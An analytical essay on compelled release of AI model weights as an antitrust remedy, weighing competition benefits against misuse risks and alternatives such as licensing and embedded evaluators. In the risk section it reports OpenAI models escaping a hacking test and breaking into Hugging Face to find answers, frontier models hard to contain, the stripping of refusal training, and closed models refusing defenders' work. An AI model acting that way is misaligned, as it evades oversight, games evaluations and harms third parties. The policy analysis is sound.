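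An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 19 of them. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so a rival would need three servers, or 24 chips. That leaves about 400 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At $20,000 each, the price NTIA used in 2024, the chips would cost $480,000.

The remaining costs are assumptions. If the rest of the servers and the network bring the total to $720,000, and the company replaces everything after three years, the hardware costs $240,000 a year. Electricity and cooling at $40,000 and an engineer at $220,000 bring the yearly bill to $500,000, regardless of how much the company uses the model. Storing each weight in one byte would reduce the hardware by about a third, usually with a small loss of quality.

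Suppose a closed lab charges an average of $10 per million tokens for a comparable model, and a hosting company offers GLM-5.2 at half that price, which is within the range Mozilla found.

| Tokens used in a year | Closed lab | Open model from a host | Open model on own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $100,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 50 billion | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 150 billion | $1.5 million | $750,000 | $500,000 |

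Buying servers becomes cheaper than paying a host only above 100 billion tokens a year, so small customers and even fairly large ones would save money by using a host. Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day would come to about 146 billion tokens a year if each used 5,000 tokens, although its Qwen models may be much smaller than GLM-5.2 and cheaper to run. The last row also assumes that the servers can handle nearly 5,000 tokens a second around the clock, which depends on how long the requests are and how evenly they arrive.

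The example suggests that, for most customers, an order to publish a closed model would mean lower prices from hosting companies. A host has to pay for machines and staff, but not for training the model. Once several hosts offered the same weights, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them. The lab had been using the difference between that cost and its old price to pay for research and earn a profit.

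### Applications and the frontier

American officials have mostly expected open models to help companies that build products, not companies that train frontier models. NTIA concluded in 2024 that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, because developers would still need compute and other resources. It thought the market for applications might become more competitive. It also warned that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it is, while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff. In September 2025 Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that building on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025).

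NTIA was right about applications, as Cursor and Airbnb show. It may have been too pessimistic about the frontier, since Mozilla found that the four models ranked just below the top four in September 2026 were all open. But Moonshot and Zhipu reached that level by training their own models. Their success is evidence that a developer can give away its weights and stay near the frontier, not that a rival could reach the frontier by receiving someone else's weights.

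Free models also tend to catch up on tasks that closed models could already do. Interconnects describes a cycle in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models move on to more valuable ones. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can no longer justify the price of the top closed model. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of business requests. Even then, customers could pay the most for the remaining 5 percent.

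If a court made a leading lab publish its model, companies that build products with it would gain the most, much as newcomers outside the telephone business gained from Bell's patents. These companies could offer the best available AI without paying the lab, and adapt it more deeply than the lab allows. Their customers would also benefit if competition forced the companies to pass on the savings.

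Hosting companies would also gain, because they could sell access to a model that previously only the lab and its partners offered. NTIA noted that open models bring business to the big cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An order meant to weaken a powerful company could therefore strengthen these three, which all have their own AI models.

With the weights, researchers could study a frontier model's internals, which they can't do through a chat window. They already study open models this way, and some also run them for everyday work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions researchers who ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines because it ran faster there than on public services and nobody would change it while they were using it.

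Rival labs would gain a better starting point and perhaps a faster way to train their own models. The House committees say Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own models to imitate those answers. With the weights, rivals could generate as many answers as their chips allowed, and the American lab could not cut them off. This might help a lab that is close behind catch up, but is unlikely to put it ahead.

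### An order that arrives too late

Antitrust cases are very slow by the standards of AI. The government's search case against Google began in 2020. The plaintiffs were still revising their proposed remedy in March 2025, in a filing that Barnett cites, and the judge ordered data sharing that September. If a similar suit in 2020 had demanded GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, the order would have come a month after OpenAI gave away gpt-oss-120b, which scores well above even GPT-4 on Epoch's index.

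An order that covered future models would avoid this problem, but it would help rivals only if the lab had to publish each model before free models of similar quality came out. The table shows how many months earlier rivals would get a model of that quality, which is roughly the time free models take to match the lab's model minus the time the lab can wait before publishing it.

| When the lab must publish | Free models 4 months behind | Free models 9 months behind |
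|---|---|---|
| At launch | 4 months | 9 months |
| After 3 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| After 6 months | No gain | 3 months |
| After 9 months | No gain | No gain |

A delay long enough to protect a lab's research budget also removes most of the benefit to its rivals. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, the lab would roughly break even if it published the weights after six months, but rivals would then gain three months at most, and possibly nothing. Publishing at launch would help rivals much more, but the lab would lose a lot of money.

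These lags are averages for overall ability, and a published model might remain the best at a particular task for longer. Some customers have also built their software around one model and would rather use it than an equally good one, so the table understates the benefit to them.

### When a release would still matter

The argument that ordering labs to release their models would do little for competition is strong because it rests on current facts rather than a forecast. Any company can already download a model a few months behind the best, and the closed labs still have customers, compute and a better model in development. Unlike Xerox's rivals, an AI company doesn't need the leader's permission to sell a competing product, and the release of one more model would not give it chips or users.

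The best argument for a release is that it would lower prices for tasks that only the newest models can do. Few companies sell models that good, so customers have little choice about price. If several hosts could offer the same model, its price would fall immediately, without anyone having to train a rival. Businesses are spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, so even a few months of lower prices could save them a lot. An order covering each new model would repeat the benefit as long as labs kept training them.

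Customers would also depend less on their supplier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a provider can't change an open-weight model once a customer is using it, and that a customer can host it privately without sending data to the provider. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers lost them for nearly three weeks. A company with its own copies could have kept using them, unless the government had also forbidden that.

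The 93-day lag understates the gap for some American buyers, who have fewer models to choose from. The Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing, as Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. A buyer that avoided all Chinese models and relied on Amazon's Ergo would be 177 days behind. Publishing a leading American model would help that buyer more than it would help a buyer willing to use Kimi. A government could also pay an American developer to build a good open model, and the House committees recommend supporting American alternatives.

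An order would matter most if voluntary releases stopped. Moonshot and Zhipu choose to publish their best models, and they could keep the next ones secret. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad, though Brand and Lambert think the reaction to the proposal was overblown because open-source releases would get automatic approval. If voluntary releases did stop, the free models would fall further behind every month, and even an order that let a lab wait a year before releasing a model would eventually give rivals something they couldn't get elsewhere.

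## What risks come with publishing a frontier model's weights?

An order to publish a model would help competition most if the model was well ahead of the freely available ones. It would also be most dangerous then, because criminals and hostile governments would gain the same new abilities as honest competitors. The FTC did not have to consider criminal misuse when it made copier patents available to competitors.

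### What the lab can no longer do

A lab that keeps its weights secret can see what people ask for, block dangerous requests, close accounts, fix faults and withdraw the model. After publishing the weights, it can do these things only on its own service, not on copies that other people run.

The lab can't recall those copies either, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, both warn. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, so they fit on an ordinary portable hard drive. The machines needed to run the model cost too much for some criminals, but others can rent them.

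If someone finds a fault after publication, the lab can release a corrected version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Users of ordinary software install security updates to protect themselves, but someone who wants a model's help with an attack would prefer the version with the fault.

Without the lab's filters and monitoring, the main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and people with the weights can undo that with further training.

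Closed models' safeguards are also unreliable. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. But a lab that notices an attack can close the attacker's account and fix the weakness, which it can't do for a model on somebody else's computer.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which doesn't show what a model can do once someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model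 further but couldn't have built one like it from scratch.

Further training cut the model's refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. The researchers then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and compared it with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

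The altered model beat experts, who scored about 20 percent, on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run a separate set of tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model.

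The extra training barely changed the model's hacking ability. The model did no better than o3 on any test, and both failed every simulated network attack unless they received hints. Most of its failures came from more general problems, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, and OpenAI released it. They had not given the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

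The method is still useful, but the reassuring result is out of date. The model tested was also weaker than OpenAI's best at the time. A month earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What government testers found in 2026

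Open models have become much better at hacking since then. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported how two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on 70 short tasks. Some tasks were suitable for technically minded beginners and others for people with ten years' experience. Both models were only a few months behind the best closed models, and their safeguards did little to hinder the testing. DeepSeek declined some tasks, but not consistently.

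Attacks with these models would also be cheap. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, compared with about $85 for the closed models of similar ability.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 and published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights. The first test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. For each flaw, the model had to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

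The second test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the simulated network. The network contained deliberate weaknesses and had no defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

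The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used those models the same way. But if a court ordered a lab to publish one of them, everyone would have a version without those safeguards.

Public evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show whether they would have helped anyone make a weapon. CAISI also tested the model with its refusal training intact, which someone running their own copy could remove.

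### Misuse so far

No major terrorist attack is publicly known to have depended on AI. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that government testers in Britain and the United States consider such an attack a credible concern. It makes nine predictions about what the first might look like.

Lesser attacks are already happening. Wallace and colleagues mention reports of people using language models to write exploits and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude, its closed model, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded. Lawfare argues that free open-weight models have also become "extremely useful" for organising attacks.

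Anthropic discovered the Claude campaign because it could see what its customers were doing, and it closed the attackers' accounts. When attackers run an open model on their own servers, no lab has a record of what they asked. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how much open models have been misused, and cases like the Claude one don't show that open models are safer.

### Can training make an open model safer?

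Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Some researchers therefore try to keep that knowledge out by removing it from the training data.

OpenAI did this to a limited extent with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving several biology data sets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After further training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on the biology tests.

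More thorough filtering has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models from scratch. The models contained much less knowledge of the subject and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. They also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

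But the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a web search. They were also tiny by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. A much larger model might work out more of what the filter had removed. Filtering is also less suited to preventing hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a software flaw as to exploit it.

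*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more work on safer open models, but accepts that some might enable severe misuse even with safeguards. Labs also have to filter training data before they train a model. If a court ordered a lab to publish a model that it had built for a closed service and had relied on monitoring to keep safe, the lab would have to train a new model on filtered data.

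### How much danger does one release add?

A model that can explain how to make a poison adds little danger if a library book explains it just as well. Researchers therefore consider a release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what is already available, as well as what the model can do. ComplexDiscovery credits a 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford with making this idea prominent in the debate. The brief found little evidence at the time that open models added much danger.

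Suppose attackers using existing models and other tools cause $1 billion of damage a year. A lab then publishes a model about as good as the free ones. Some attackers switch to it, but they can do little they couldn't do before, and the damage rises by 2 percent, which makes the marginal risk $20 million a year.

If the lab's model is well ahead of the free ones, releasing it might raise the damage from $1 billion to $3 billion a year. The marginal risk is then $2 billion a year until an equally capable free model would have appeared anyway. The release adds $1 billion of damage if that would have taken six months, and $4 billion if it would have taken two years.

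These figures are invented, and they leave out defenders, who could also use a published model, which would reduce the damage. But UK AISI describes the months between a closed model and an equally capable open one as time to prepare, because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses first. Publishing early takes that time away, so the damage might stay higher even after other free models caught up.

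Releasing gpt-oss was close to the $20 million case, but publishing one of the best American models in July 2026 would have been closer to the other case. In the Chrome test, those models could use about half the flaws to take full control, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any of them. *Beyond the Binary* argues that open models differ too much in ability for one rule to suit them all.

Marginal risk can also mislead a regulator who looks only at the latest release. If each of ten releases raises the danger by 5 percent over the one before, a court that asks only whether each model is much more dangerous than the last could approve all ten, even though together they raise the danger by 63 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation, and Wallace and colleagues recommend considering the total danger as well as the increase.

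### The models the labs have kept back

The hardest case is a model its own developers are afraid to release. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

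Employees' fears are weaker evidence than published tests, and outsiders can't easily check them. But models have gotten out of control in at least one publicly known case. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to. If a lab published a model that behaved like this, many people with weaker security than OpenAI's would run it, and nobody could switch off every copy.

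Publishing a frontier model's weights would carry the largest marginal risk of any model release, and that risk would be the hardest to estimate. Wallace and colleagues could compare gpt-oss with several open-weight models that were about as capable, but no open-weight model would be close enough to a frontier model for a similar comparison.

An order that covered only models on sale would give the lab another reason to keep its best ones for internal use. Employees at both companies were already debating whether to do this. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A secret model can still escape, or help the few people who control it gain power over everyone else.

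### What openness protects

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders check the lab's claims about it. A lab may miss a fault or choose not to disclose it, but thousands of researchers with the weights could look for it and publish what they found. UK AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. A lab could instead give researchers access to a closed model, but it would choose which ones and could end their access.

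Defenders also benefit from a model that nobody can take away. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to use leading American closed models to analyse the evidence. According to ComplexDiscovery, those models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also credits open-weight models with helping to stop the attack.

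This is a strong argument for having good open models, but a weaker one for publishing the best ones. A free model was enough for Hugging Face, even though its attackers included an unreleased OpenAI system. The lab could also have solved the problem by letting trusted defenders use its closed models with fewer restrictions.

Concentrated power is dangerous in itself. If two or three companies control the most capable AI, those companies or a government that controls them can decide who may use it. Published weights would let other companies, universities and countries use the AI without their permission, although authoritarian governments would get the weights too.

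Publishing a model's weights also adds less risk if someone else is about to publish a similar model. Lawfare reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer thinks it possible to keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. If so, withholding a model only delays their access. That is a good reason not to worry much about publishing a model that is two months ahead of others, but rivals also gain little from such a model, which weakens the case for ordering its release.

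### The July 2026 letter

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French AI developer Mistral. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It conceded "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control, but said that defenders need comparable models because attackers already use advanced AI. It also said that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

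OpenAI and Google signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) within days, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* of 27 July, chief executive Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted to ban open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against companies that train models on competitors' answers on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

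Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions, and thought China would have to take part for them to work.

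Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open models, Meta and Mistral publish open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Anthropic denies wanting to ban open-weight models, but the journalist Mike Masnick was unconvinced. The full title of his 2026 article, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that the company just wants to ban "everything that makes them good". Masnick sees training a model on another model's answers as ordinary learning, not theft, and thinks American restrictions would leave the world building on Chinese models.

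David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the testing proposal. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes the warning that models would wait in "long queues" for approval and that China would not accept the same limits. Amodei had conceded part of this by saying that testing needed to be global. Sacks's point about China is weaker for models that an American court orders a lab to publish, because a national testing rule would still cover them.

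The letter asked the government to let developers publish their weights, not to require it. OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their leading models closed. Supporters of compelled release can use the letter's arguments about competition and outside scrutiny, but they can't assume its 270 signatories agree with them.

### What compulsion adds

A developer that publishes by choice can test the model first, then delay or cancel the release. OpenAI took as long as it needed to test gpt-oss, and the results were one reason it went ahead. It could have withheld the weights if the results had been worse. An order might require the same tests but leave nobody free to delay or cancel the release because of the results.

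The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed OpenAI model, shows how valuable a delay before release can be. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, says it got access on 26 October 2026 and reported on 30 October that an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when the outer filters were switched off. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

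The early version would have been much more dangerous if its weights had been published. The outer filters blocked these requests throughout testing, so the closed service would have had some protection even if the model had not been corrected. Someone with the weights could have run the model without those filters, and could also have trained away the corrected model's refusals.

Existing open models also make compelled release look safer than it is likely to be. Their developers chose to publish them, and at least some held back models that seemed too dangerous. A court would be more likely to order the release of a model that its developer wanted to keep private, and an antitrust court would probably choose one from a leading lab.

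Voluntary release isn't always careful, however. Moonshot published Kimi K3 four days after government testers reported that its safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks. A court order with strict conditions, such as outside testing that a hurried developer might skip, could be safer than a careless voluntary release of the same model.

The court would have trouble knowing whom to believe and could not rely on either side's tests alone. A lab fighting an order has a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger, since safety may be its best excuse for keeping a profitable secret. A lab negotiating a settlement has an incentive to understate the danger, especially if the alternative is a breakup, and the government's lawyers might also want to play down the risks of a deal they had just agreed to.

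Responsibility would also be unclear if someone used the published model to cause serious harm. Victims can at least argue that a lab that publishes by choice was careless, but a lab ordered to publish would reply that it had no choice and had warned the judge. The person who removed the safeguards might be impossible to find, and victims generally can't sue a judge over a ruling. They could have nobody to sue unless the order or a statute settled in advance who would be liable.

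The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, according to ComplexDiscovery. A lab that obeyed an American order to release its weights might still have to answer to European regulators for a model it no longer controlled.

A judge could reduce several of these problems by ordering publication only if the model passed an independent test. Someone would then have to decide how much biological or hacking ability was too much, and revise that limit as free models improved. Antitrust judges have no experience of setting such limits, and a lab that wanted to avoid publication would have a reason to fail the test.

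## What could an order require short of publication?

A court that wanted to help only a lab's competitors could order something milder than publication. Microsoft was allowed to withhold security details, and only qualified competitors can get Google's search data. Nobel and colleagues point out that each part of an AI system can be more or less open, so a court has a range of choices.

| Order | Barrier it removes | Danger it leaves | Who supervises | How the lab could evade it |
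|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service on equal terms | Having no frontier model to build products on | Requests that get past the lab's filters | A monitor with access to prices, logs and accounts | High prices, slow service, late access to new versions |
| Licences to vetted companies | The same, plus dependence on the lab as supplier | Theft or leaks from a licensee | Security inspectors at every licensee | Demanding security that nobody can afford |
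| Release of an older or smaller model | Very few, as free models are often as good | Little, for the same reason | Someone to check the file once | Choosing a useless model |
| Release after a fixed delay | The same as publication, for fewer months | Whatever the model still adds on that date | Someone to decide when the clock starts | Delaying the launch or renaming the model |
| Release after a safety test | The same as publication, if the model passes | Anything the test missed | An independent tester | Failing on purpose |
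| Inspection by outside evaluators | None | Problems that the evaluators can't see or can't disclose | A court or regulator that can enforce access | Narrow access and heavy redactions |

### Selling access on equal terms

Leading labs already sell access to their models over the internet. An equal-access order would make a lab serve any law-abiding company, including its competitors, at the price, speed and quality its own products get. Local telephone companies faced a similar requirement after AT&T gave them up in 1984. They had to connect every long-distance carrier on the same terms as AT&T.

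The order would mostly help companies whose products compete with the lab's, such as makers of programming tools. The weights would stay on the lab's servers, so the lab would keep its safeguards. Rival labs would gain less, because labs usually forbid customers from training competing models on the answers they buy. A court could lift that ban, but the lab would then lose some of the reward for its research.

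The simplest way to evade the order is through prices. Suppose the lab charges outsiders $10 per million tokens, while its own programming tool sells for the equivalent of $8. An equally efficient competitor that matched the $8 price would lose $2 on every million tokens, before paying any staff. A monitor could require that the lab's tool be able to make a profit if it paid the same price as outsiders, but checking this would mean going through the lab's internal accounts.

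The lab could also send outsiders' requests to slower machines, give its own tool each new version a month early, or study competitors' requests to see which features to copy. It could close a competitor's account and call this a safety measure. The monitor would need test accounts, server logs and a fast way to settle complaints. If the lab ran short of chips, as Moonshot did in July 2026, the monitor would also have to decide who should wait.

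Judges dislike this kind of work. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing makes courts act as central planners who set prices and terms. That case was about whether a company had to share at all, not how to remedy a proven violation, but a court that ordered sharing as a remedy would face the same practical problem.

### Trusting other companies with the weights

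A licensee would get its own copy of the weights, so it would depend less on the lab. In return, it would have to keep the copy secret, leave the safeguards on and let inspectors in.

How much security this takes depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each class. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes three of these levels. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against crime syndicates or disloyal employees, and level 5 against a hostile state that has made the company a priority target.

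At Level 5, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), staff can reach the weights only from secure rooms of the kind governments use for secret intelligence. The weights are kept on a network with no internet connection, the company vets every piece of hardware that handles them, and experts regularly test the security by trying to steal the weights. The company would almost certainly need help from national security agencies to meet these requirements.

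Level 5, RAND's top security level, is hard to combine with running a business. RAND notes that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns level 5 into 43 specific requirements and aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Suitable buildings, hardware and staff take years to prepare, so a court that insisted on level 5 today might find no eligible licensees. If it accepted level 3, a determined foreign government could probably get the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends research into hardware that would protect the weights, which might eventually make licensing safer.

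Every licence also creates another place from which a model can be stolen. RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including bribing an employee, going through a supplier, and finding an extra copy with weaker protection. Two of the leaks RAND cites happened after the developer had shared the model. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

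Suppose the lab has a 2 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and each licensee, being less experienced, has a 5 percent chance. With five licensees, the chance that at least one of the six companies loses the weights is 24 percent. With 20 licensees, it is 65 percent. These invented figures assume that the companies' risks are independent. In practice, several licensees might share the same faulty software, and a thief who could choose would start with whichever company had the weakest security.

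Even organisations that only test models attract attackers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and that attackers had probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses.

Licensees' engineers would learn things about the model, and inspections could not undo that. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some valuable know-how can pass to a competitor in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A court that wanted more competition might welcome this spread of know-how, but the lab would have good reason to object if the order was supposed to cover only the weights.

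### Older models, delays and tests

An order to publish an older or smaller model would be the easiest to carry out, because a supervisor would only have to check that the published file was the right model. But free models catch up in roughly four to nine months, so a two-year-old model would give competitors almost nothing new. It would still help customers who had built software around it and researchers studying how the lab's models had changed.

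A fixed delay gives the lab time to earn its money back before it publishes the weights. The order has to say when the delay begins. If it began at launch, a lab could gain time by using the model internally first. Starting it at the end of training is no better, because labs keep adjusting their models afterwards. The least bad starting point is probably the first serious use of the model, inside or outside the company, but the supervisor would need the lab's internal records to know when that was.

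The court also has to set the delay long before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be on the release date. Free models might have caught up by then or stalled. The order could instead require publication only once a free model was equally capable. That would be much safer, but competitors would get the weights only when they no longer needed them.

If an order required a safety test before release, the court would not have to guess about the future, but the result would depend largely on how the test was worded. Nobel and colleagues cite S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have imposed duties after release, such as monitoring, that developers of open-weight frontier models could not meet. A court that required the lab to be able to stop misuse after release would never order a model published.

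The test could also miss problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to see the training as well. This would make a release test slower and more intrusive, but a published model can't be withdrawn if a later test finds a problem.

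A lab would be less tempted to fail a safety test on purpose if failing had consequences. For example, if a model is too dangerous to publish, the order could require the lab to offer it as a service on equal terms.

### What outside evaluators can see

Late in 2026, two leading labs showed how much outsiders can learn about an unpublished model. Until then, most evaluators had tested models remotely. That June, for example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet under a confidentiality agreement, and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its findings.

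Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff got company equipment, desks and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic couldn't veto their findings, but it could remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decided what fell into those categories.

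The evaluators learned things that no outsider could have found by using the model. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also disagreed with the company publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

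OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Some of them can examine source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

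Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit during which OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

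None of this helps competitors, and the labs intend it that way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, giving the same reason but accepting that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, under the same title, that this reinforced concerns about labs putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy within a week.

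The evaluators also depend on the labs' goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at the labs, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. A court order could fix the last problem, as it did for the committee that read Microsoft's source code. Court-appointed evaluators could also help enforce other orders, for instance by checking whether competitors were getting the same version of a model that the lab used in its own products. They would need colleagues who understood prices and contracts, because safety evaluators aren't trained in these.

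### One case, four orders

Suppose a court finds that a lab unlawfully excluded rivals by making cloud companies promise not to host competing models and by refusing to sell its newest model to companies whose programming tools competed with its own. The lab has a frontier model that just went on sale and another that is two years old. The court would cancel the exclusive contracts in any case, but it would also have to decide what else the rivals need to recover from the exclusion.

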